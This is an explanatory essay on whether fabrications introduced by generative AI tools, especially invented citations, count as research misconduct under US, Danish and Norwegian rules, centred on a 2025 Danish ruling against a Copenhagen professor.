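# Whether Fabrications Introduced by AI Tools Count as Research Misconduct

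## What research misconduct rules require, and how AI tools invent content

A perspective piece in the medical journal *Digestive Diseases and Sciences* had 14 references, 12 of them invented, meaning the cited works do not exist. Resnik and Hosseini (2026), in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*, list this among several cases they attribute to generative AI, software that writes text or makes images on request.

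Many governments and universities define research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism committed with a required degree of fault. Fabrication roughly means making something up and presenting it as real. The United States settled on its definition in 2000, and Denmark's 2017 Act on research misconduct does not mention AI. A researcher who publishes something a chatbot invented usually hasn't made anything up personally, and may believe it is true. Has that researcher committed misconduct?

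### The test and its wording

Investigators in the United States, Denmark and Norway apply much the same test. They ask whether the researcher committed a prohibited act, whether it was serious enough to count as misconduct, and what the researcher knew, intended or neglected. The evidence must also meet a set standard of proof. If any of these requirements isn't met, there is no finding of misconduct, though the researcher may still have breached a lesser standard of conduct.

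In the United States, 42 CFR Part 93 governs misconduct in research that the Public Health Service supports, which includes everything the National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds. Its current wording comes from the Department of Health and Human Services' *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024). Universities must apply it to allegations they receive on or after 1 January 2026. For older allegations they use the 2005 text, unless the university and the accused researcher both choose the new one in writing. A finding of misconduct requires a "significant departure from accepted practices of the relevant research community", an intentional, knowing or reckless act, and proof by a preponderance of the evidence (eCFR, *Title 42*).

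Denmark's rule is the Act on research misconduct (*Lov om videnskabelig uredelighed m.v.*), which the Danish parliament passed in April 2017. It covers fabrication, falsification and plagiarism committed intentionally or with gross negligence in planning, performing or reporting research. Fabrication must be "undisclosed", a word that was added late. In the notes to the bill, printed in the parliamentary record, Folketingstidende, the ministry explains that some disciplines use constructed data properly, so only construction that the researcher keeps from the reader should count. A simulated dataset that is labelled as simulated is therefore not fabrication in Denmark.

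Section 8 of Norway's Research Ethics Act defines research misconduct as fabrication, falsification, plagiarism and "other serious breaches" of recognised norms of research ethics. *Uttalelse i klagesak*, a March 2026 ruling by the national commission that hears appeals in misconduct cases, quotes the section in full. The case concerned six invented references in two articles. Sweden took a similar approach when it revised its law in 2019, according to Knut Jørgen Vie, who has compared the Scandinavian reforms.

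| | United States | Denmark | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 42 CFR Part 93, as revised in 2024 | Act no. 383 of 26 April 2017, section 3 | Research Ethics Act, section 8 |
| Prohibited acts | Fabrication, falsification, plagiarism | Fabrication, falsification, plagiarism | Fabrication, falsification, plagiarism and other serious breaches of recognised norms |
| Fabrication | "making up data or results and recording or reporting them" | "Undisclosed construction of data or substitution with fictitious data" | No definition in section 8; the preparatory works mention constructing data, descriptions, information and results |
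| Seriousness | Significant departure from accepted practices | Excludes cases of little significance for the research | Serious breach |
| Fault | Intentional, knowing or reckless | Intentional or grossly negligent | Intentional or grossly negligent |
| Standard of proof | Preponderance of the evidence: more likely true than not | None in the Act | Clear preponderance of probability |

The English wording for Denmark is that of the Danish Board on Research Misconduct, the national body that rules on cases there.

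The American and Danish definitions of fabrication both refer to data, and a reference is not obviously data. Resnik and Hosseini think a reference counts as data only where the findings rest on it, as in a review article. The two countries also judge seriousness differently. American investigators compare the researcher's conduct with what colleagues accept, while Danish investigators ask how much the invented material mattered to the research. A researcher who pads a background section with invented works has departed a long way from accepted practice, even if the findings barely depend on that section, so the same paper could meet the American test for seriousness and still be excluded as too minor in Denmark. Accepted practices include those that funding agencies establish, so what NIH tells its grantees about AI can help set the standard that investigators later apply.

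In Norway, Granskingsutvalget reads the word "serious" in the Act as limiting fabrication too. The commission considers constructing data or information to be the core of fabrication. It puts errors involving made-up content that border on inaccuracy and carelessness at the fringe, and does not treat them as serious breaches without further argument.

Norway sets the highest standard of proof. It requires a clear preponderance of probability for all the facts on which a finding rests, whereas the American standard is "more likely true than not". The Danish Act does not specify a standard, but in practice the Board requires a firm basis for a finding. Its annual report, Nævnet for Videnskabelig Uredelighed's *Årsberetning 2025* (2026), describes a 2025 case about animal data that colleagues could not reproduce, in which the Board found no fabrication because it lacked a sufficiently certain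 basis for assuming any. Under the American regulation, the institution or HHS must prove misconduct, and an accused researcher who raises an affirmative defence must prove that defence. Whoever decides the case must give due weight to credible evidence of honest error.

Proving that a reference is invented is usually easy, because a search for the work finds nothing. Establishing how it got into the paper and what the researcher knew at the time is harder. Investigators do not always have to settle the cause. In the Norwegian case, the university's committee thought it clearly probable that AI had produced the references, but the author denied using AI. The national commission concluded that nobody had shown how the errors arose, but it still assessed the author's responsibility.

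### Degrees of fault

The rules sort researchers by state of mind. Take one invented reference in one published article, and vary only what the researcher knew and did:

1. Honest error: the researcher looks up every reference in a library catalogue, and the false one gets through because the catalogue itself contains a faulty record.
2. Negligence: the researcher keeps untidy notes, reads the reference list in a hurry and misses the false entry.
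3. Gross negligence: the researcher pastes whole passages with their references from a chatbot into the article and submits it without opening a single source.
4. Recklessness: the researcher has caught the same chatbot inventing references before, and sends the list off unchecked anyway.
5. Knowledge: the researcher searches for the work, finds that it does not exist, and leaves the reference in.
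6. Intent: the researcher asks the chatbot to make up references so that a thin section looks well supported.

No single country uses every degree of fault. The lowest that can amount to misconduct in Denmark and Norway is gross negligence. The American regulation does not include gross negligence, and its lowest degree is recklessness. HHS defines acting recklessly as proposing, performing or reviewing research, or reporting its results, "with indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification, or plagiarism". Acting knowingly means acting "with awareness of the act", and acting intentionally means acting with the aim of carrying out the act.

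According to the gloss on the Online Ethics Center's *Federal Policy on Research Misconduct*, a person is reckless if they are aware of a large and unjustifiable risk and negligent if they are unaware of it. So if the researcher in the third example didn't know that chatbots invent references, they might be guilty of misconduct in Denmark but not in the United States, where investigators would have to show that they knew of the risk.

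The Danish ministry deliberately chose the lower threshold. It wrote in the notes to the bill that misconduct should require blameworthy conduct but include gross carelessness, because the system is meant to protect the credibility of research. A researcher should not escape a finding of misconduct by pleading a lack of intent. In 2025, the Board found at least gross negligence by a researcher who had used AI to construct passages and references for a journal manuscript. Also in 2025, it found no gross negligence by a group whose grant application contained eight invented references, because an outside consultancy had written that part and the researchers had reviewed the whole application under their own internal guidelines.

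Every rule in the table requires more than ordinary negligence for a finding of misconduct. In the Norwegian ruling, the commission held that an author should have a system for keeping track of references and should read the text closely enough to catch errors like these. It attributed the failure to negligence but did not call it gross negligence.

Honest error has no official definition. HHS proposed one for the new American regulation but dropped it after most commenters called it unnecessary. The regulation still says that research misconduct "does not include honest error or differences of opinion". Universities also asked for examples to help them tell careless supervision from reckless supervision. In response, HHS tightened the definition of recklessness but did not include examples in it.

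### Who decides

Danish law defines a category wider than misconduct, questionable research practice, as a breach of generally accepted standards for responsible research, including those in the national code of conduct. The ministry describes misconduct as the most serious subset of these breaches. An invented reference that does not meet the definition of misconduct can therefore still be a questionable research practice, and a different body usually handles such cases.

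In Denmark a complaint goes to the institution where the researcher did the work. The institution sends the Board a statement of the facts within three months, and the Board decides whether there was misconduct. The Board consists of a high court judge, who chairs it, and eight to ten academics from different fields. Its rulings cannot be appealed to another administrative authority. It considers grant applications and articles, including unpublished manuscripts. Universities handle lesser breaches, known as questionable practice, and the Board can refer a case to them when it finds no misconduct but suspects such a breach. In 2025 it found misconduct in two cases and referred five to universities. Thomas Riis, a law professor who chaired the University of Copenhagen's committee on questionable practice for several years, sees a risk in this division because universities may not all judge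 their researchers' use of AI in the same way (University Post, *When does an AI error become research misconduct?*, 2026).

Norway has more levels of review, and they can disagree. In the case of the six invented references, three bodies examined the same articles. The faculty found a less serious breach, but the university's integrity committee then found misconduct by both the doctoral candidate and the supervisor. The candidate appealed, and the national commission found a breach that was not serious and therefore not misconduct.

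American universities are primarily responsible for their own cases. They assess whether an allegation is credible and specific, hold an inquiry, and open a full investigation if the inquiry warrants one. The official who makes the final decision cannot also be the research integrity officer who administers the procedure. The Office of Research Integrity (ORI), a unit of HHS, then reviews the outcome and can make its own finding, which it sends to the researcher in a charge letter. The eCFR text requires the letter to explain how to contest the finding. Universities can still handle questionable practices under their own standards. Some commenters on the 2024 revision wanted HHS to include such practices in the definition of misconduct, but it declined.

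Funders and journals act alongside these bodies. According to a notice by NIH and ORI staff, NIH works with ORI when it suspects misconduct through the use of AI tools, and may act against non-compliance with its own terms, depending on the extent of the problem. The notice also cites the definition of misconduct used by the National Science Foundation, another large American funder, which covers acts that a person commits through tools, including AI-based ones. A journal can correct or retract an article on its own authority, but a retraction is not in itself a finding of misconduct.

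### How a language model produces a reference to nothing

A language model is a program that continues text. During training, developers feed it trillions of words, split into short pieces called tokens, and adjust its internal numbers until it predicts the next token well. Each token has a position in an abstract space where words that often occur together are close to each other. In Resnik and Hosseini's example, "dog" is near "puppy" and far from "dinosaur".

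References in this training text nearly all follow the same form: surname, initials, year, title, journal, volume, pages. That form appears millions of times, so a model learns it thoroughly. Unless a work is famous, its own reference may appear only once or twice in trillions of words, which has little effect on the model. As a result, the model can reproduce the form of a reference far more reliably than it can recall which references exist.

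Suppose a researcher asks for a source on sleep loss and memory in hospital nurses, and the model has no connection to a library or a search engine. It starts with a surname, and names common in sleep research are the likeliest. After the surname comes a year, probably a recent one. The title follows, out of words that suit the request, and then a journal that prints such articles, with a volume number in the right range for the year. At every step the model computes how probable each possible next token is, given everything so far, and the program picks one. For a reference of n tokens the probability of the whole is

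P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × P(t₃ | t₁, t₂) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁).

Each factor in this product measures how well a token fits the text before it, and none measures whether the article exists. Because each part of the citation depends on the earlier parts, the parts agree with each other. The author works in the field and the journal covers the subject, so the citation looks right to an expert.

Small errors also add up. If a model had a nine in ten chance of getting each of five parts right, and the chances were independent, the whole reference would be right only 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). Some false references therefore combine a real author and year with a title that does not exist. The same process produces true and false references in the same confident form, and Resnik and Hosseini note that current tools give no estimate of how certain an answer is, so a reader has to look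 for the work to find out whether it exists. In one test they cite, 6 to 46 per cent of the references that OpenAI's older model GPT-4o produced on mental health were invented, depending on the disorder, as one would expect if the model had learned some literatures better than others.

When an AI tool can search, it turns the question into a query, fetches records or web pages, and adds their text to the model's input, so the model has a real title and journal to copy. This helps a great deal, and Resnik and Hosseini, citing industry reports, credit validation steps with lowering the rate of invention in products such as ChatGPT. But the model still writes its answer by prediction, and it may do so without searching at all. If the search returns nothing useful, the model can fill the gap from memory. It can also merge two records or change a digit while copying. A search can even return an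 invented reference that somebody else has already published, which then looks like confirmation. And when the model copies a real reference perfectly, the work may still not support the sentence that cites it.

### Where invented content enters

The same mechanism produces passages of text, numbers and descriptions of studies, and image generators similarly work from learned patterns. Researchers now use these tools at almost every stage, and invented content can enter during literature search, drafting, language polishing, reference formatting, image making and data analysis.

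When a researcher asks an AI tool for sources, a wary reader might at least check the reply for invented ones. Drafting is riskier because a request for an introduction produces claims and references together, and the claims may be as unfounded as the references. A researcher who then replaces a false reference with a real one has still kept a claim that the tool wrote without a source.

A language model can introduce errors even when a researcher asks it only to polish or format a text, because it writes the passage out again, token by token. A reference list submitted for a change of style can come back with a different title or a missing co-author. Translation carries the same risk. The researchers in the Norwegian case offered roughly similar explanations, though none involved AI: repeated revisions, references moved when they reordered the list, translated titles, and two rounds of language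 editing by a commercial firm. The firm replied that it was careful about changing references, put any remarks on them in comments and delivered its edits as tracked changes. The faculty did not think that ordinary editing could account for the errors.

Invented images and data affect a study's findings more directly. An image tool can add detail to a micrograph that the microscope never recorded, and NIH says that altering images with AI without full disclosure may be falsification. An AI assistant analyzing data may fill in missing values or report the result of a calculation it never ran. NIH also says it could be fabrication or falsification to generate data with AI and claim to have obtained it another way, or to present references that do not exist "overtly as real". In all of these cases, NIH requires that the researcher acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.

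## A Danish case of ten invented references, from complaint to ruling

On 9 May 2025 the Danish Board on Research Misconduct found misconduct for the first time in a case about AI. Case 2024-07 concerns a professor at the University of Copenhagen who submitted a manuscript to a journal. Its introduction had ten passages citing works that do not exist, and he had produced both the passages and the references with AI. One of the works was attributed to John Doe, a placeholder name for an unidentified person. The journal's editor noticed the errors, and the professor withdrew the manuscript. He accepts that he made a mistake but disputes that it was misconduct.

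### The complaint

The case began at the university's Practice Committee (Praksisudvalget), which handles questionable research practice at Copenhagen. A complainant alleged that the professor had used AI to fabricate text and references. The complainant also alleged double publication, because the manuscript was a translation based on an article the professor had already published in Danish, and he had not mentioned it.

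The dates below come mainly from the committee's annual report, Praksisudvalget's *Årsberetning 2025*, and from University Post's *Embattled Hans Bonde seeks to reopen landmark AI ruling* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 June 2024 | The Practice Committee receives the complaint |
| 12 July 2024 | The committee sends the case to the Board, because the alleged fabrication could be misconduct |
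| January 2025 | The professor leaves his post |
| 9 May 2025 | The Board finds misconduct and returns the allegation of double publication to the committee |
| 14 August 2025 | The committee declines to examine that allegation |
| September 2025 | The professor asks the Board to reopen the case |
| November 2025 | The Board refuses |
| August 2026 | A newspaper names the professor |
| September 2026 | The professor's lawyer confirms a new request to reopen |

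The committee dropped the double publication allegation because it was much less serious than what the Board had already decided. It added that researchers quite often base an international publication on an earlier one in Danish.

The Board ruled ten months after the referral. According to *Country Report Denmark*, from the European Network of Research Integrity Offices (ENRIO), after a referral the Board obtains any further information it needs, gives the accused a chance to make a statement and decides by majority vote. In this case it handled everything in writing and was unanimous.

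The Board publishes its rulings without names. The professor's name became public only when the newspaper Kristeligt Dagblad obtained case documents through a freedom of information request. According to B.T.'s *Anerkendt dansk professor brugte falske kilder* (2026), which summarises that newspaper's story, the university will not say whether the ruling had any consequences for him, because it regards this as a personnel matter. He had retired shortly before the ruling.

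### Fabrication

The Board can only judge scientific products. Three months earlier, it had dismissed another Copenhagen case for this reason. The complainant had accused a researcher of misrepresenting a clinical trial in a written statement to the European patent authority, and the Board found that the statement was not a scientific product. The professor's manuscript was a research article that he had submitted for publication, and the Board ruled on it even though he had withdrawn it.

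The Board then considered whether he had committed a prohibited act. It held that a researcher who creates fictitious references and uses them in reporting research, without disclosing it, commits fabrication under section 3 of the Act. It said that "data" in that section must be read broadly, an interpretation that Copenhagen law professors now dispute among themselves. The Board called it "undisputed" that the text and references were fictitious in all ten instances.

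According to the ruling, the professor had "constructed" the passages and references "by use of AI". The Board thus attributed the invention to the person who used the tool and submitted the result, not to the software, although he had not thought up any of the titles himself. This attribution matters in every such case, because if a chatbot's inventions were nobody's act, the Danish inquiry would end before considering what the researcher knew or should have checked. Here, the Board left the professor's state of mind to the next part of the test, which deals with fault.

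The construction also has to be undisclosed. In its summary of the case, the Board (Nævnet for Videnskabelig Uredelighed in Danish) records that the professor had disclosed neither the fictitious passages nor his use of AI. The Board did not have to decide whether a general note about AI use would have been enough. It probably would not have been, because a sentence thanking a chatbot for help with the text does not tell a reader which ten references are invented.

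### Gross negligence

On fault, the Board began by repeating general remarks about AI that it first made in February 2025, when it cleared the applicants in a grant application case. It wrote that AI is advancing rapidly and covers many kinds of model, including chatbots, image generators and speech recognition. It added that people must regard it as a known problem that AI tools can generate false answers.

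"Known" here means generally known. The professor told Kristeligt Dagblad that this was his first experience of AI in research. If so, he may have had little idea of how chatbots behave, which could have been a serious obstacle to a finding of recklessness in the United States. Gross negligence leaves more room to ask what a careful researcher would have known, and the Board's remark helps to answer that question. One could object that the Board made the remark in 2025 about something that happened by June 2024 at the latest, within about a year and a half of ChatGPT's release, when the problem may have been less widely known. His lawyer does not appear to be relying on this argument.

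The professor regretted what had happened and attributed it mainly to pressure and stress, supplying statements from a doctor and a psychologist. The Board replied that, under its practice, such circumstances when an article is written and submitted generally cannot affect the assessment of fault, and it found that his did not change the conclusion.

The Board had reasoned the same way two months before, in a case about a PhD thesis with nine plagiarised passages, where it gave no weight to the candidate's account of how the PhD had gone or of their writing technique. It does consider other facts about the individual, such as what they knew and did. In December 2025 it ruled on a PhD candidate whose co-author statement misdescribed how the work had been divided. It found that the candidate had manipulated research material but was not grossly negligent, because the candidate had no reason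 to think that the other first author disagreed and had tried several times to contact them. The professor's stress might explain why he did not check the references, but it gave him no reason to believe that they were sound.

The Board concluded that he had acted with "at least" gross negligence, citing the nature and extent of the ten instances, his own position on the matter, and his long experience as a researcher. Because gross negligence was enough, the Board did not need to decide whether he had acted intentionally. It also used the phrase "at least" gross negligence in both of its 2025 rulings on plagiarised PhD theses.

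The professor has called the passages "absurd" and openly fictitious, and says his mistake could not have done any harm because anyone could see it was pure fiction. This weakens his defence on the question of fault, because he could have seen it too, and the more obvious the invention, the less care he can have taken with his own introduction. His lawyer, Jonas Christoffersen, more or less concedes this. When University Post asked whether the professor should also have found the errors easy to spot, Christoffersen agreed and said this was "precisely why the mistake was so stupid". Thomas Riis, a law professor and former chair of the Practice Committee, rejects the defence outright. He compares a reference from an AI tool to one from a colleague, which a researcher still has to check against the original source. That comparison also suggests why the Board could hold long experience against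 someone new to AI, since experienced researchers already know how to look up a source.

### Significance

The Board still had to decide whether the fabrication mattered enough to the research. It considered the number and nature of the invented references and their significance for the article's scientific message. It noted that they were in the introduction, which influences the research design. Overall, the Board judged that they were not "entirely peripheral", a phrase from the notes to the bill, and therefore found misconduct.

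The argument about research design is the weakest part of the Board's reasoning. In general an introduction does influence design, because researchers choose a question and a method in light of what others have found, and a false account of earlier work can misdirect a study. But this manuscript was an English adaptation of an article that the professor had already published in Danish. The research was finished, so passages that a chatbot supplied for the English version can hardly have shaped its design. The Board could still have said that the inventions mattered for reporting, which the Act also covers, because they would have given readers of the introduction a false picture of the field. Its ruling does mention the scientific message. Reporting seems a better ground than research design, though the ground is weaker if the inventions were as easy to recognise as the professor says.

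### The requests to reopen

The professor has no administrative appeal, so he can only ask the Board to reopen the case or go to court. The Board refused his first request, made in September 2025, because he had presented no new information that justified reopening the case.

The new request rests on a 36-page legal opinion by Rasmus Grønved Nielsen, a law professor at the same university, who concludes that the ruling has significant legal errors and is invalid. Nielsen wrote the opinion unpaid at the professor's request, and Christoffersen is also working unpaid. Christoffersen wants the Board to send the case back to the Practice Committee, which could then consider whether the mistakes were questionable research practice.

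In part of the request, Christoffersen argues that a finding of misconduct is so serious that the Board needs a very solid basis for it, and that it had no such basis. Both sides agree that the works do not exist, so the doubt can only be about how the Board applied the law to them. Nielsen's main reason for doubt is that references used as background are not data.

The request also challenges how the Board treated the professor's health. According to Christoffersen, the professor was in an "entirely exceptional and difficult personal situation" when he submitted the manuscript, and nobody can judge how negligent a person was without asking how that person was doing at the time. In Christoffersen's view, the Board applied its general rule without properly assessing him as an individual, and it never heard him in person. Asked whether the professor could therefore not be held responsible,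 the lawyer said, "I would not go that far." Christoffersen argues that the professor's condition should have been part of the overall assessment, but does not say that it excuses him. The Board can answer that it considered the specific circumstances and found that they made no difference, though how convincing that is depends on how closely it examined them.

The remaining argument, that the mistake was not serious enough, is harder for the Board to answer. Nielsen points out that the invented passages changed neither the analysis nor the conclusions, and Christoffersen adds that such obvious nonsense would never have got through peer review. They can also compare the case with a later decision, from December 2025, in which the Board (Nævnet for Videnskabelig Uredelighed) considered a PhD thesis with 38 instances of plagiarism from three sources, most of them in a background chapter. The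 Board again found at least gross negligence. But it held that the plagiarism had little significance, because none of it was in the parts where the candidate had analysed material and made an intellectual contribution, and it referred the case to the university as possible questionable practice.

Christoffersen thinks plagiarism is the worse offence, and asks why 38 instances of it in a background chapter should count for less than ten invented references in an introduction. The Board could have answered that plagiarised background text may be accurate and mostly harms the people who wrote it first, whereas an invented study misleads every reader who relies on it. Instead, it said that an introduction influences research design, but a background chapter in a thesis does so at least as much. Unless the Board explains why this did not count against the PhD candidate, the two rulings are difficult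 to reconcile.

Christoffersen acknowledges that the request contains no new facts, only a fuller legal analysis, so the Board could turn it down for the same reason as before. The professor could then go to court, where Nielsen predicts that "the decision will be set aside". Christoffersen is more cautious and hopes a lawsuit won't be necessary. The Board's secretariat has confirmed receiving the request, but no decision had become public by early December 2026.

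## Which AI inventions count as fabrication

The Danish and American definitions of fabrication both refer to data. The chatbot invented references for the Copenhagen professor, and his lawyer argued that these were not data. The lawyer could hardly have said the same of invented measurements or interviews. So the kind of thing a tool makes up matters, even before anyone considers what the researcher knew.

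### Data and images

Few people would dispute that passing off AI output as an observation is fabrication. Resnik and Hosseini give the example of a researcher who uses generative AI to create fake data or images for a manuscript or grant application. They expect most scientists, ethicists and lawyers to agree that this meets the definition of misconduct, which leaves the researcher's state of mind as the main point of dispute.

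In May 2026 staff of NIH and ORI published a list of situations that they may look into.

| Use of AI | What it could amount to |
|---|---|
| Generating data and claiming to have obtained it another way | Fabrication or falsification |
| Altering images without full disclosure | Falsification |
| Presenting references that do not exist "overtly as real" | Fabrication |
| Copying substantial portions of text without disclosure | Plagiarism |
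| Generating a whole paper or grant application that may contain incorrect, misleading or copied information | Not specified |

The staff qualified every entry with "could" or "may" and added that they do not plan to raise concerns about researchers who use AI responsibly.

Using AI-generated data is misconduct when a researcher misrepresents where the data came from. A researcher who asks an AI tool for 500 artificial patient records to test some software, and labels them as artificial, deceives nobody. If the researcher then puts the same records in an article and says they came from a hospital, they are fabricated data. The American definition also covers made-up results, so publishing an average that an AI assistant made up instead of calculating can be fabrication even when the raw data are genuine.

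An image generator can produce a micrograph, a picture taken through a microscope, of cells that never existed, and publishing it as real is fabrication. Altering a genuine micrograph is falsification. It is harder to say which applies when a tool sharpens a blurred micrograph by adding detail learned from other pictures. The NIH and ORI staff advise researchers to disclose their specific editing processes, which at least lets readers judge how much of the picture came from the microscope.

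Disclosing AI use does not always protect an American researcher from a finding of misconduct. ORI published guidance on generative AI on 14 August 2026. According to *The Research Integrity Challenge Behind ORI's New AI Guidance*, a summary by the consultancy Ankura, ORI accepts that disclosure may help a researcher's defence, but investigators can still find misconduct if the disclosed use departs significantly from accepted practice. Danish law is more lenient, because only undisclosed construction counts as fabrication there.

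A researcher might also reply that the software made up the data. The National Science Foundation (NSF) addresses this defence in its new definition of misconduct, which applies to funding awarded on or after 8 December 2025. Old Dominion University's *NSF has Updated it Research Misconduct guidelines on using AI* reproduces the wording. It covers fabrication, falsification and plagiarism that a person commits directly or "through the use or assistance of other persons, entities, or tools", and it names AI-based tools. The Danish Board attributed the professor's references to him although its Act has no such clause. The NSF clause settles who committed the act, but it does not change the list of prohibited acts, so it does not help decide whether a reference is data.

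Neither Resnik and Hosseini nor the NIH and ORI staff cite a finding against an actual researcher for passing off AI-generated data or images, but ORI's ordinary image cases suggest how it might treat one. In March 2026 ORI announced a finding against a researcher who had reused images of western blots, which show proteins as dark bands, spliced them together and relabelled them as different experiments. ORI called this "falsifying and/or fabricating" and did not choose between the two. The false images were in a manuscript that the researcher never submitted, and ORI found that two progress reports to NIH also contained false results. If an image generator had drawn the bands, ORI would have had no obvious reason to classify the act differently.

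Fabrication would be harder to prove for a generated band than for a reused one, because there may be no original to compare it with. ORI says its guidance deals with proving misconduct "beyond the use of AI detectors alone", and Ankura explains that ORI does not want a detector's output to be the sole basis for a finding. The committee has to consider all the evidence and determine whether the research took place as reported, which in practice means looking for specimens, raw files and colleagues who saw the work.

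Missing records don't prove that anyone invented data. In the Danish case about animal data that colleagues could not reproduce, the researcher had reported nine animals in each group, but the files did not contain data from nine. Nævnet for Videnskabelig Uredelighed found no fabrication because it thought the researcher might have analysed several tissue samples from the same animal and wrongly counted them as separate animals. Someone who had generated the missing measurements with AI might leave equally incomplete records. With invented references, by contrast, anyone can show that the cited work does not exist, and the dispute is about whether inventing it was fabrication.

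### References that function as data

Resnik, at an NIH institute, and Hosseini, at Northwestern University, used to think that invented references were never research misconduct, but they now think some are. They write that, to their knowledge, no expert on research integrity had publicly argued this before. Their argument concerns misconduct in the legal sense, where an act either is misconduct or is not. In the ethical sense, they say, research behaviour runs along a continuum from honest reporting to faking data.

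They first rule out two of the three prohibited acts. An invented reference is not plagiarism, because it gives credit, though falsely, and takes nobody's work. It is not falsification, because the tool made up a citation rather than changing an existing one. That leaves fabrication, which requires made-up data or results.

Resnik and Hosseini borrow two definitions of research data because, they say, the federal misconduct regulations do not provide one. The US Office of Management and Budget's 1999 rules on administering grants defined data as recorded facts that researchers generally accept as "necessary to validate research findings". The European Union's 2019 directive on open data uses similar wording and also includes documents that researchers use as evidence. Resnik and Hosseini conclude that a citation is data when the findings can't be validated without it.

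Most citations don't meet that test. Authors cite to give credit, to supply background, to justify a method or to support an interpretation. But the author of a review article collects the literature, extracts information from it and reaches findings on that basis. In a bibliometric study, which measures patterns in publishing, the author counts and classifies the references themselves. Resnik and Hosseini say that references function as data in "at least" these two kinds of research. An invented reference might qualify as provable misconduct under the American regulations, in their view, when three conditions hold:

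- The researcher used a generative AI tool to produce citations to non-existent works for a research document.
- The citations function as data because they directly support the findings.
- The researcher showed indifference to the risk of fabrication by not checking the tool's output.

They seem to mention AI only because it is their subject. Their reasoning about data would apply equally to a researcher who typed the false references by hand, although they suspect this is rare.

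The borrowed definitions of research data fit less well than Resnik and Hosseini suggest. The European definition covers documents "other than scientific publications", so it excludes published articles. Resnik and Hosseini could answer that a reviewer's table of included studies is not a publication, and that an invented reference adds a false row to it. I think this answer works, but it means that the fabricated data are the reviewer's table entry, not the reference in the bibliography.

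Resnik and Hosseini answer two objections. One is that they stretch the definition beyond what its drafters meant it to cover. They concede that the drafters were probably not thinking of chatbots, but reply that rules have to apply to new technology. This is only a partial answer, because people could invent references long before AI and the drafters still chose the words "data or results". The borrowed definitions answer the objection better than the appeal to new technology does.

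The other objection is that universities could receive more allegations than they can handle. Resnik and Hosseini reply that they are not asking anyone to audit old papers, and that only some invented references would count as fabrication. Even some of the examples they use to show how serious the problem is might not qualify. A *PLOS ONE* study with 18 invented references out of 76 compared blended learning with traditional teaching, so its findings presumably rest on students' results. In the medical perspective piece with 12 invented references out of 14, the argument may have rested on the literature, but it is unclear whether a perspective has findings in the sense that a review does.

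David Sanders, a Purdue University biologist known for his work on research integrity, takes a stricter view. He told Times Higher Education's *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?* that invented references might be misconduct in themselves if they are repeated and show "intentionality or recklessness". If authors don't bother to check their references, he asked, how can anyone trust them to scrutinise their data? Unchecked references are a good reason to examine the rest of the paper more closely. But references are not data, and American investigators must find a prohibited act before the researcher's recklessness matters.

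ORI's position has moved closer to Resnik and Hosseini's. In the May list, NIH and ORI staff wrote that presenting non-existent references as real could be data fabrication, without distinguishing between kinds of paper. According to Ankura, the August guidance says that an invented reference may fall outside the definition when references are not data or results, but could be fabrication when they form part of the research data, as in a literature review. The two documents are compatible, because the May list says only "could", but the August guidance gives an American researcher a better defence for an invented reference in an introduction.

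### Primary sources or any construction

In Denmark the argument is about what "data" means in the Act's definition of fabrication. In his opinion for the professor, Rasmus Grønved Nielsen argues that data are generally the primary material a researcher studies, such as measurements or historical sources. He does not think the term covers literature cited only as background. The professor's lawyer says in University Post: "Data concerns the object of the research."

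Thomas Riis bases his reply on the Act's preparatory works, the official notes that explain a bill to parliament and that Danish lawyers use to interpret the law. He told University Post that according to these notes, data should be "interpreted broadly and include all instances of undisclosed construction". He finds it difficult to see why fictitious sources should be an exception. Morten Rosenmeier, another Copenhagen law professor, would not comment on the case but agrees that fictitious information can be fabricated data. In his view, it doesn't matter whether a person or a machine wrote it, as long as the researcher presents it as genuine data.

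Nielsen's reading is closer to how researchers use the word "data", since few would call their reference list data. The history of the Act also gives it a little support. The October 2016 draft bill, Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om videnskabelig uredelighed m.v* (2016), defined fabrication without the word "undisclosed". The ministry added that word because some disciplines properly use constructed data, which suggests that it had datasets in mind and not bibliographies. But that reason concerns when constructed data is acceptable, not what counts as data, and Riis can point to a direct instruction to read "data" broadly. If he reports the notes accurately, Nielsen has to explain why that instruction doesn't cover references.

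Taken literally, though, Riis's version makes the word "data" redundant. A researcher who invents an ethics committee's approval number has constructed something without disclosing it, which may be serious, but it would be strange to call the number data. A court could avoid that result by reading the notes as covering every way of constructing data, but not the construction of anything else. That reading would leave open whether references are data.

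A broad reading of "data" is less drastic than it sounds under the Danish Act, because the Board can consider a wide range of inventions at the start and still dismiss most of them later on fault or significance. It cleared the grant applicants on fault. The Act also has no residual category for other serious breaches. Norway does, so Granskingsutvalget, which places invented references at the edge of fabrication, could still find another serious breach if a reference fell outside it. In Denmark, if a reference is not data, the case normally goes to the university as questionable practice, however bad it is. This gives the Board a practical reason to read "data" broadly, though that reason would not settle the matter in court.

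### The same invention in three papers

Suppose a chatbot invents a 2021 trial by five authors in which 12 of 100 patients who took a certain drug developed liver injury. Three researchers believe the trial is real and cite it in different papers.

One researcher is writing a systematic review of the drug's side effects. Her four real trials each had 100 patients, two of whom developed liver injury, so the true rate is 8 in 400, or 2 per cent. Including the invented trial doubles the rate she reports to 20 in 500, or 4 per cent.

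Another researcher is studying how many authors medical articles have. His 50 real articles from 2021 have 200 authors in total, an average of 4. Adding the invented trial raises the average to about 4.02, with 205 authors over 51 articles. His study isn't about liver injury, but it relies on two false claims, that the article exists and that it has five authors.

The third researcher has tested the drug on liver cells in a dish. Her introduction says that a clinical trial has linked the drug to liver injury, and she cites the invented trial. Her measurements are real and would be the same without the reference.

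| Reading of "data" | Systematic review | Bibliometric study | Laboratory introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resnik and Hosseini: needed to validate the findings | Data | Data | Not data |
| Nielsen: the material under study | Data | Data | Not data |
| Riis: any undisclosed construction | Data | Data | Data |

Nielsen was writing about background references, so the entries for the review and the bibliometric study extend his criterion. The extension is fairly straightforward, because reviewers study published trials and bibliometricians count articles. The three readings therefore differ only on the laboratory paper, which has the same kind of reference as the professor's manuscript. The invented article in the bibliometric study counts as fabrication under all three, which is slightly awkward. It is plainly a false data point, but it moved the average by only 0.02, which a Danish board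 might well consider too little to matter.

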